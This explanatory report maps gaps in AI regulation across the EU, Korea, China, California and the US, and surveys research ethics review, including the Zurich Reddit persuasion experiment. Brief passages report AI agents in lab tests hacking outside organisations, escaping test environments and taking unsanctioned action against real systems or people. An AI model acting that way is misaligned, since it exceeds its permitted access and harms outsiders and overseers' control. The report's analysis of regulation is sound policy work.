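# Gaps in the international regulation of AI safety and ethics, and who could fill them

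## What counts as a regulatory gap, and who makes the rules for AI

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, technical standards and official guidance that govern how organisations build and use AI systems. No world authority writes these rules. Each country makes its own, the European Union (EU) has a common law, the AI Act, and many international bodies have issued voluntary principles for countries. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks and that other firms build into products) come mostly from the United States and China, while their risks affect people everywhere.

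Scholars speak of a regulatory gap when a technology develops faster than the law that should govern it. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, gives the example of in vitro fertilisation, which meant a child could have a birth mother and a different biological mother, so lawmakers had to work out the rights of each. Gutierrez reviewed the academic literature and found fifty existing or expected gaps that AI causes in the United States. Only 12 percent were novel. In 20 percent AI made an old rule obsolete, in 26 percent a rule covered too much or too little, and in 42 percent it was unclear how existing law applied. Gutierrez concluded that adapting old rules would deal with most of the gaps. The literature in the review stops in early 2018, before today's general-purpose models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the present. Even so,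 an older law may already cover what looks like an AI gap.

Those categories describe how a gap arises, but knowing what is missing is more useful for deciding who could close it. In this sense, a regulatory gap exists where a risk or activity should be governed according to a stated benchmark, but a rule, legal force, enforcement, territorial reach or coordination is missing.

### Five kinds of gap

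A duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons can illustrate all five. Specialists call such help "uplift". Schwab and colleagues use the word for a significant increase in anyone's capability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A tester might ask the model difficult laboratory questions, or compare how far volunteers get with and without its help.

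EU law imposes this duty. Companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among them. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code names four risks that a company must always assess, including weapons of this type. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

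Outside the EU there may be no rule at all. Schwab and colleagues searched South Africa's statutes, guidance and strategy documents for provisions on general-purpose AI and found none. The only candidate was a draft national policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. A company that offers a model there has no AI-specific duty to test it for biological risks.

In other places a rule exists without legal force. A ministry can publish guidance that asks developers to run the biological test, and a developer that ignores the guidance breaks no law. Lawyers call this soft law, as opposed to hard law, which a court or authority can enforce. Japan and Kenya both address the evaluation of models, yet Schwab and colleagues found no hard law on it in either country. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample of twenty puts a binding evaluation duty on the developer of a model. (The sample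 leaves out the United States and China.)

For a year, the EU had rules for general-purpose AI models that nobody could enforce. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that released a new frontier model in between without assessing biological risk would have broken the law, but no authority could have penalised it. That gap has now closed. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

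The office may not have enough staff to check the answers. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in that team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that also found the projected staffing and budget inadequate.

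A binding, enforced rule can still fail to cover the actor able to comply with it, sometimes because of geography or timing. The AI Act covers foreign companies that supply the European market, but a developer may keep a model for its own use or lose control of it during testing. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. In other cases, the law puts duties on the wrong company. Schwab and colleagues found that in most of the countries they studied, duties fall on businesses that buy or use AI, or on online platforms. A bank that rents access to a model, for example, can't determine what information about pathogens the model can provide.

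The last kind of gap is one of coordination, where several authorities each hold part of the job and none is responsible for the whole. Buzbee, a legal scholar, named this the "regulatory commons" problem. When many regulators could act, each has an incentive to leave even a widely recognised problem to the others. Biological risk is prone to this because the relevant knowledge and powers are divided. A health ministry knows about pathogens, a security service knows who might want them, a government laboratory can test a model, and a market regulator can take a product off sale. If the laboratory finds that a model gives dangerous help, but no procedure carries that finding to someone who can act on it, at home or in another country, the test achieves little. This is a real risk because governments in the twenty jurisdictions set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on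 its findings.

The labels matter because a missing rule needs a legislature, while an unenforced one may only need staff and money. A United Nations advisory body classifies gaps differently, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts them by legal regime. The paper calls the AI Act's gap conceptual, because the Act regulates a system and its provider and barely touches the individual actions that an AI agent takes. It considers the gap in the main US government framework, from the standards agency NIST, the easiest to close. Revising the text would close it, but the framework would still be voluntary, which could leave another gap open.

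### Safety and ethics

Safety rules, such as the biological test, aim to prevent harm from failure, misuse or loss of control. Ethics rules protect rights, fairness and consent, and determine who is accountable for a decision. An example is a duty to tell a job applicant that software rejected her and to let her contest the result.

Gaps in safety and ethics rules tend to leave different evidence. The most serious safety harms are rare, so a gap in safety rules can remain for years without an identifiable victim. Unfair decisions happen daily, and the people affected can complain if they find out.

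In practice, AI safety and ethics overlap a good deal. The European Commission puts threats to fundamental rights on the same list of systemic risks as biological weapons and loss of control. Schwab and colleagues mention sexual images of children, which violate a child's rights but must be addressed partly through training data and safety tuning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a medical AI system in a health centre in Karnataka, India, that can order a confirmatory test without human involvement. The system complies with India's medical device rules. An unnecessary test is a safety problem, and who is accountable for ordering it is an ethical question. Even the biological test raises ethical questions if it uses human volunteers, who must give informed consent.

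### The stages of a model's life

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists devise methods, gather data and run experiments | Universities, company laboratories, funders, ethics committees |
| Training | A developer turns data and computing power into a model | The developer, with its data and cloud suppliers |
| Internal use | The developer's staff work with the model before or without releasing it | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
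| Release | The developer offers the model to outsiders, as a service or a download | The developer (the "provider" in EU law) and market regulators |
| Use in products | Other organisations build the model into their work or their goods | Deployers, sector regulators and users |

The order of these stages is looser than a table suggests, because developers keep training models after release. The stage at which a rule applies still matters a great deal, because dangerous abilities develop during training and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues add that no single application reveals these abilities, which is why a test for biological risks makes most sense early and on the model itself.

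*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compared governance frameworks and found them more specific about deployment than about data governance and the first phase of training. The AI Act has the same imbalance. But AI can cause harm before release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

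### Who makes the rules

**National governments** pass laws that courts can enforce, but some have passed far more AI law than others. China has legislated for each generation of AI as it arrived, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, whereas the United States still has no minimum federal standard for AI. Some American states have partly filled this gap. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, puts duties on developers of very large models.

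**The European Union** makes law that binds all its member states. Its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other AI systems. Gao Ya reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026) that only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

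**Standards bodies** such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical specifications. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

**Intergovernmental organisations** mostly produce soft law, which is not legally binding. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have both adopted recommendations on AI ethics. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the only binding international treaty on AI.

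**Safety institutes** are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without power to regulate them. The UK's institute is the best known.

**Companies** write internal safety policies and sign codes. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show compliance some other way.

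*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and standards for AI as increasingly fragmented, with firms unsure which to follow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for a central authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls this premature and argues that many overlapping bodies can adapt faster than a single one, and that if one fails another can take over.

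Buzbee's theory points to the weakness in that argument, which is that overlap protects the public only if the bodies do the work. If five institutes share responsibility for the biological test and each assumes another has run it, there is a gap, but the organisation chart looks the same as it would if all five had run the test and provided redundancy.

### What a claim of a gap needs

To support a claim that a country "has a gap" on biological-weapons testing, for example, a researcher needs a benchmark for what the country should cover, a documented search of its rules, and some test of what happens in practice.

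Writers often describe regulatory gaps without stating the benchmark they are using. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that claims of widening gaps are vague because "regulatory adequacy" has no agreed definition. A benchmark can come from another country's law, a treaty, an expert panel or a company's own promise, and the choice affects which gaps appear. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's high coverage in their results. A country that does not require testing has a gap when measured against EU law, but its government may reply that it never accepted EU law as the benchmark.

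Failing to find a rule is evidence of a gap only if the search was thorough. Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and regulators' guidance, used the same search terms for every jurisdiction, and had an outside expert review each country's results. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing these steps, and "coverage uncertain" where they could not finish a search. They excluded defence and national security because governments often keep those rules unpublished, and an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. This exclusion is a serious limitation for biological weapons, because a government could have a confidential testing agreement with a developer that no search of public documents would find.

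Practical effect is the hardest part to establish. Schwab and colleagues coded what legal texts require but did not observe what anyone does. A country without a testing duty may be safe enough as long as every developer that serves it runs the biological test anyway. In other cases, the law is strict but developers skip the test or run it badly. Even a test that developers carry out faithfully may still fail to reduce the danger. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal measures against catastrophic harms, including bioweapon misuse, as uncertain. They used a structured survey of 24 experts to identify the most promising measures.

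No single kind of evidence supplies all three parts. Statutes, treaties and expert panels provide benchmarks, and public consultations and opinion surveys show which benchmarks people want. These sources can't prove that a rule is missing, so researchers also code and count legal provisions, which can prove it within the limits of the search. To judge practical effect, they have to compare companies' conduct with their promises, follow how regulators use their powers, and study incidents to see whether the rules worked.

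## Reading the major laws: where binding duties begin and end

To find gaps in a country's law, a lawyer reads it and asks who bears each duty, what triggers it, which people or activities fall outside it, who can enforce it, and when it takes effect. One bad answer is enough to leave a risk uncovered. For example, a duty to check hiring software for bias does little for job applicants if it binds only the employer, who can't inspect the software, or if it doesn't take effect until 2028.

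Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems at each "shall", "must" or "may", because each of these verbs usually introduces a new obligation with its own subject and conditions. This gave 111 candidates. They removed statements that only grant permission or introduce other requirements, and those addressed to the Commission or certifying bodies, which left 87. Four raters with AI backgrounds then sorted the 87. Only a minority dealt directly with a risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most require companies to set up a process or keep a document, and one covers only the provider's contact details. The number of duties in a law is therefore a poor measure of how much it protects people.

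### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act bans a few uses of AI systems, such as detecting employees' emotions at work (except for medical and safety reasons). High-risk uses carry heavy duties, and chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties. All other systems carry none. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing its proposal put 85 percent of systems in this last group.

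Hiring is one of the high-risk uses. The maker of a tool that screens CVs must manage the tool's risks, keep logs, check the quality of its data, allow for human oversight and register it in an EU database. A bank that uses the tool is a deployer and has lighter duties.

The duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer, whatever customers do with the model. Every developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A second tier of duties applies to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

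The 10²⁵ threshold is flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. But models below it are not classified automatically. Somebody has to evaluate the model and recognise what it can do, so a dangerous model trained with little compute could go unclassified for some time.

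*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a developer in the upper tier four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The Commission can now obtain access to the model itself and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

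These articles use words like "adequate" and "state of the art" without defining them in technical terms. The Code of Practice supplies the detail, and developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance or, like Meta, do so another way. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no duties) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity. A model developer can gain that presumption by following a harmonised European standard, and then counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. Signing the code therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will be treated as compliant, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. If a signatory dropped one of the code's tests, the Commission would have to argue that Article 55 required that test or something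 equivalent.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act covers foreign companies that supply the EU market. It also covers foreign users of an AI system if people in the EU use its output. Article 2, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts private, non-professional users from deployer duties and excludes most research done before a product reaches the market.

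The widest exclusion covers systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies to private contractors as well as armies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that lawmakers excluded military AI because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework for it.

Much depends on the word "exclusively". A developer that sells one model to the public and to a defence ministry still owes the Act's duties for the civilian product, but it owes none for a version built only for the ministry. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, says that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and does fall under the Act. An AI tool that a security service shares with the police could end up in dispute. Verfassungsblog adds that other applicable laws may limit the exclusion.

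Lawmakers deliberately left military AI out of the Act. Amending the Act would be an odd way to close this gap, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A claim that military AI is under-regulated needs a benchmark from international law rather than from the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus deferred

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring by sixteen months from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year. It did not change the dates for the general-purpose model rules, and it added two bans.

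| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale before August 2026 |
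| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The two bans took effect on 2 December. The maker of a general image generator violates them only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

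The delay will last longer for some products than the table shows. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and one unit on sale exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor could sell the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Many vendors retrain and update their software, so the exemption most helps those whose products rarely change.

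Machinery is another weak point. The Omnibus took AI-enabled machines out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The regulation requires these to apply by 2 August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap". Until the Commission adopts them, factory robots depend on general machinery rules.

The Omnibus also settled who supervises which AI systems. The AI Office has sole responsibility for systems made by the same company as the model they use, with exceptions in areas such as courts and law enforcement. According to the European Commission, it also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office breaches the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

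### Korea and China

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and like the EU's Act it exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets other conditions in a government decree, its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues treat risk assessment and model evaluation as separate areas of governance, a distinction that matters under Korea's law because a company can assess risk on paper without anyone running a prescribed test on the model.

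Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. During that period, Korean companies have legal duties but face no fines for breaching them, much like model developers in the EU before August 2026.

China has no single AI law. Its binding rules cover recommendation algorithms (since 2022), synthetic media (since January 2023), generative AI services (since August 2023) and labels on AI-generated content (since September 2025). The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The generative AI rules don't cover a company that develops generative AI without offering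 it to the Chinese public, or a Kenyan firm that downloads a Chinese model for its own customers.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. These plans create no binding duties until an authority enacts them.

### California and the White House

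California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the EU's upper tier of duties but to none under SB 53. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

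The law mainly requires disclosure. The developer decides which tests to run and what result would be too dangerous, and must then follow the framework it publishes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's 3 percent fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

The two laws also define the harm differently. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gomez and others, who found no direct counterpart to that category in the EU regime. A company can't simply reuse its European paperwork in California, and saying that both places have "rules on serious AI risk" would hide the difference.

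The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It asks agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, though press accounts often describe the period simply as 30 days before release.

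The scheme is voluntary. By its own terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or create rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government. The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so helping people make pathogens would not bring a model under it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order formally imposes nothing on developers, but asks whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates". Outsiders can't easily check, because although the framework was due by 1 August, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The order does not mention preempting state AI laws, so it does not affect SB 53.

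### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose a large Californian company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and sells access to it in Germany, Korea and Kenya. In each country, a local software firm builds a hiring tool on the model, and an employer uses the tool to sort applications. The table lists the binding, AI-specific duties as of early December 2026.

| Place | Developer of the model | Software firm that builds the hiring tool, and employer that uses it |
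|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | No duties under SB 53 |
| Germany | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Now: disclosure, if applicants talk to a chatbot. From 2 December 2027: full high-risk duties for the software firm and lighter ones for the employer |
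| Korea | Risk assessment and reporting to the ministry, if the system meets the decree's conditions; notices and labels for generative AI | Software firm: notices to users and high-impact duties. Employer: generally none, because the Act treats it as a user |
| Kenya | None | None |

In Germany, the developer already has to answer to an authority that can fine it, but the hiring tool that applicants would encounter will carry almost no AI-specific duties for another year. EU law treats the German software firm as the provider of an AI system. If the firm trains the model further on German CVs, it takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In Korea, the gap instead concerns the employer who makes the hiring decision.

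Kenya's row may not stay empty, since Schwab and colleagues count the country among those drafting the most demanding duties for providers in their sample. In the meantime, other countries' laws might give Kenyans some protection, because they use the same model as Germans. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of this. Christoph argues that a developer can keep the model identical everywhere and change only its documentation, giving full disclosure to European customers and the minimum to everyone else. Iradukunda had argued a year earlier that the EU's code does set a global baseline for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures act on the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

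Both can be right about different duties. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the refusals will probably reach users in Nairobi as well as Berlin, but incident reports and a regulator who takes complaints won't. A developer that instead relies on a separate filter added on top of the model can easily switch it off in one market.

The table records companies' legal duties, but companies may not fully comply with them. It also doesn't show how strong the enforcers are. The Omnibus, for instance, requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure, so a reader can't tell from the regulation whether the EU has met that requirement. The Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

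### How far general law fills the gaps

An empty cell in the table means there is no AI-specific law, but other laws may still apply. Kenya has had a Data Protection Act since 2019, and it applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. The AI Act expressly leaves EU data protection, consumer and product safety law in place. Critics of new AI rules argue that such laws already fill many of the supposed gaps, and Gutierrez's finding that most American gaps needed only an adaptation of old rules lends some support to their argument.

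They have a good case on hiring. A German applicant whom software rejects this week can rely on EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and gives her a right to human review. Equality law also forbids discrimination whether a manager or a program is responsible. These protections are hard to use because she has to find out that software made the decision and then prove that it treats people like her worse. The AI Act would help by making vendors keep logs and documentation and letting equality bodies request documents through the market regulator. But vendors don't have to keep those records until December 2027, so for another year she may lack the evidence to use the rights she already has.

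The case of Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, is less favourable to the critics. In January 2026 manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, and within weeks the Commission opened an investigation under an existing law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Six months later EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make such images, although they acknowledged in the Omnibus that the conduct may already violate criminal law. They had reason to do so, because criminal law typically punishes the person who makes the image, and the Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms. A small company selling an "undressing" app from its own website could fall outside both, but the new ban applies to the company that puts the tool on the market.

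Product liability is about to get stronger in the EU, where a revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but discrimination is not among the harms covered. The threat of paying compensation later also deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns.

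That weakness matters most for the biological test from the start of this report. Murder and the possession of biological weapons are crimes almost everywhere, and Executive Order 14409 tells federal prosecutors to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud when criminals use AI. These laws apply to people who commit or attempt a crime, and none of them requires a developer to find out before release whether its model would help such a person. Officials can sometimes use general law to stop a product quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but they have to know about the danger first, and no law in Kenya requires anyone to look for it.

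## Rules for AI research and for models not yet released

Most of the duties described so far begin when a company offers an AI product to others. Before that point, the oldest safeguard is ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it. Medical scandals shaped this system. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Ethics committees therefore ask mainly whether the people being experimented on consented and whether the study could hurt them. Much AI research has no human subjects, and any harm it does is likely to fall on people who encounter the finished model later.

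### What American review boards cover

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency and 14 other federal bodies adopted shared regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule. Committees called institutional review boards apply it. Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* explains that the rule covers a project if it is "research" and involves a "human subject". Auburn University's *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions* reproduces the rule's definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person from whom the researcher gets data by intervening or interacting with them, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information.

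The Common Rule covers a biological-weapons test of a model if the test uses volunteers, because they are human subjects. If the researchers only question the model themselves, there is no human subject and a review board has nothing to review, although the model is just as dangerous. Even in the volunteer study, under the rule, the board must not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. The board therefore protects the volunteers but does not consider whether the results might help a terrorist, and it may be that nobody else does either.

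Collecting public posts to train a model usually doesn't require review either. The rule counts information as private only if the person could reasonably expect it to stay private, and it exempts most studies that reuse publicly available information, even when that information identifies people.

The Common Rule also covers only research that a federal department conducts or sponsors, as J. J. Keller's *Definitions* explains, so a company that pays for its own experiments is outside it unless another law applies, such as the rules on clinical trials of medical devices. In 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people, and published the results with academics from Cornell University. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself for internal purposes.

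Universities often go further than the law requires. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) received no federal funding but had ethics approval for all 19 institutions. The University of Michigan's board reviewed the trial for Michigan and ten other universities, and the remaining eight conducted their own reviews. A company could have run the same trial on its own customers without any of these reviews.

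### What AI conferences check

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which gives conference organisers some influence over how they behave. NeurIPS, one of the largest, makes authors fill in a checklist, which includes a question about approval for research on human subjects. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a paper on the advice that chatbots give, answers "yes" because a departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University had approved its study with human raters. Authors whose work involves no people can answer "N/A". NeurIPS's guidelines leave it to each country and institution to decide whether approval is necessary, so a laboratory where none is required can answer truthfully without having had a review.

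Other questions on the form cover wider social effects. But the conference sees the paper after the research is finished, and its main sanction is rejection. A company that doesn't publish its results never fills in the form.

Stanford University has tried reviewing social effects earlier. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants there must describe how their project could harm society and discuss the risks with a panel before the university releases the money. The researchers who ran the scheme, led by Michael Bernstein, reported in 2021 on its first 41 proposals. Of the applicants who answered their survey, 58 percent felt the panel had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one wealthy university, rests on the applicants' own impressions and has no comparison group. It can't show that the panel prevented any harm. Completed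 checklists are weaker evidence still, because each records only what one team declared about itself.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, learned that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on them without their consent. The researchers wanted to know whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could change people's minds. Their bots posted more than 1,700 comments over several months in the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed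 to Black Lives Matter, among others.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand and approved arguments based on values. The researchers went further and tailored arguments to individual users, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*. The committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The researchers did not follow its recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). They defended themselves by citing the committee's approval and arguing that asking for consent in advance would have been impractical.

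404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a university spokesperson as saying that the ethics committee's decisions were "not legally binding". Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases and on the human body, but leaves most social science to the universities' own rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit, a private company protecting its platform, banned the accounts and was the only party to threaten legal action.

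In this case a committee saw the plan and identified the problem in time, but it had no legal power to insist on its changes and apparently no routine for checking what the researchers did after approval. A better definition of "research" or "human subject" would not have helped.

### China's compulsory committees

China has given ethics review of AI the legal force that the Zurich committee lacked. It issued general measures for all the sciences in 2023, and in April 2026 ten government bodies issued measures for AI, which took effect immediately. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the AI measures cover universities, hospitals and companies. They apply to any AI research or development in China that may put human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development at risk.

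The project leader must submit the algorithm's design, the data sources, the expected uses, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to review the project, though two are enough for low-risk work, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It considers whether the training data could cause discrimination, whether users can intervene in how the system runs, and whether logs make it possible to trace responsibility. An American board would ask few of these questions, because they concern the technology and its later users as well as the people in the study. The committee must normally review the project again within 12 months and can suspend it.

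Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, organised by the government:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

A Zurich-style persuasion bot would probably fall into the second category. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens doesn't clearly fit any category. Its developer would still need approval from an ethics committee, but normally its own, and the measures do not prescribe a test for biological risks. Some projects can skip the expert review if they already go through one of China's registration schemes for algorithms and AI services and that scheme includes an ethics check.

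The committees also serve a political purpose. CSET, which translated the 2025 draft, describes their task as confirming that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. Another country could copy the procedure without the political test. It would first want to know how often the committees refuse or change a project, but the rules are eight months old and their text doesn't contain that information.

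### What the EU exempts as research

The EU's AI Act, whose text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. A chatbot that psychologists build only to study loneliness would fall under Article 2(6), while a company's early experiments with its next commercial chatbot would fall under Article 2(8).

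The Act still covers some research. If scientists use an ordinary commercial AI system in their work, all the Act's duties for that system still apply, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on real applicants before release needs an authority's approval for its plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the Digital Omnibus extended this testing regime to more products from 2 August 2026.

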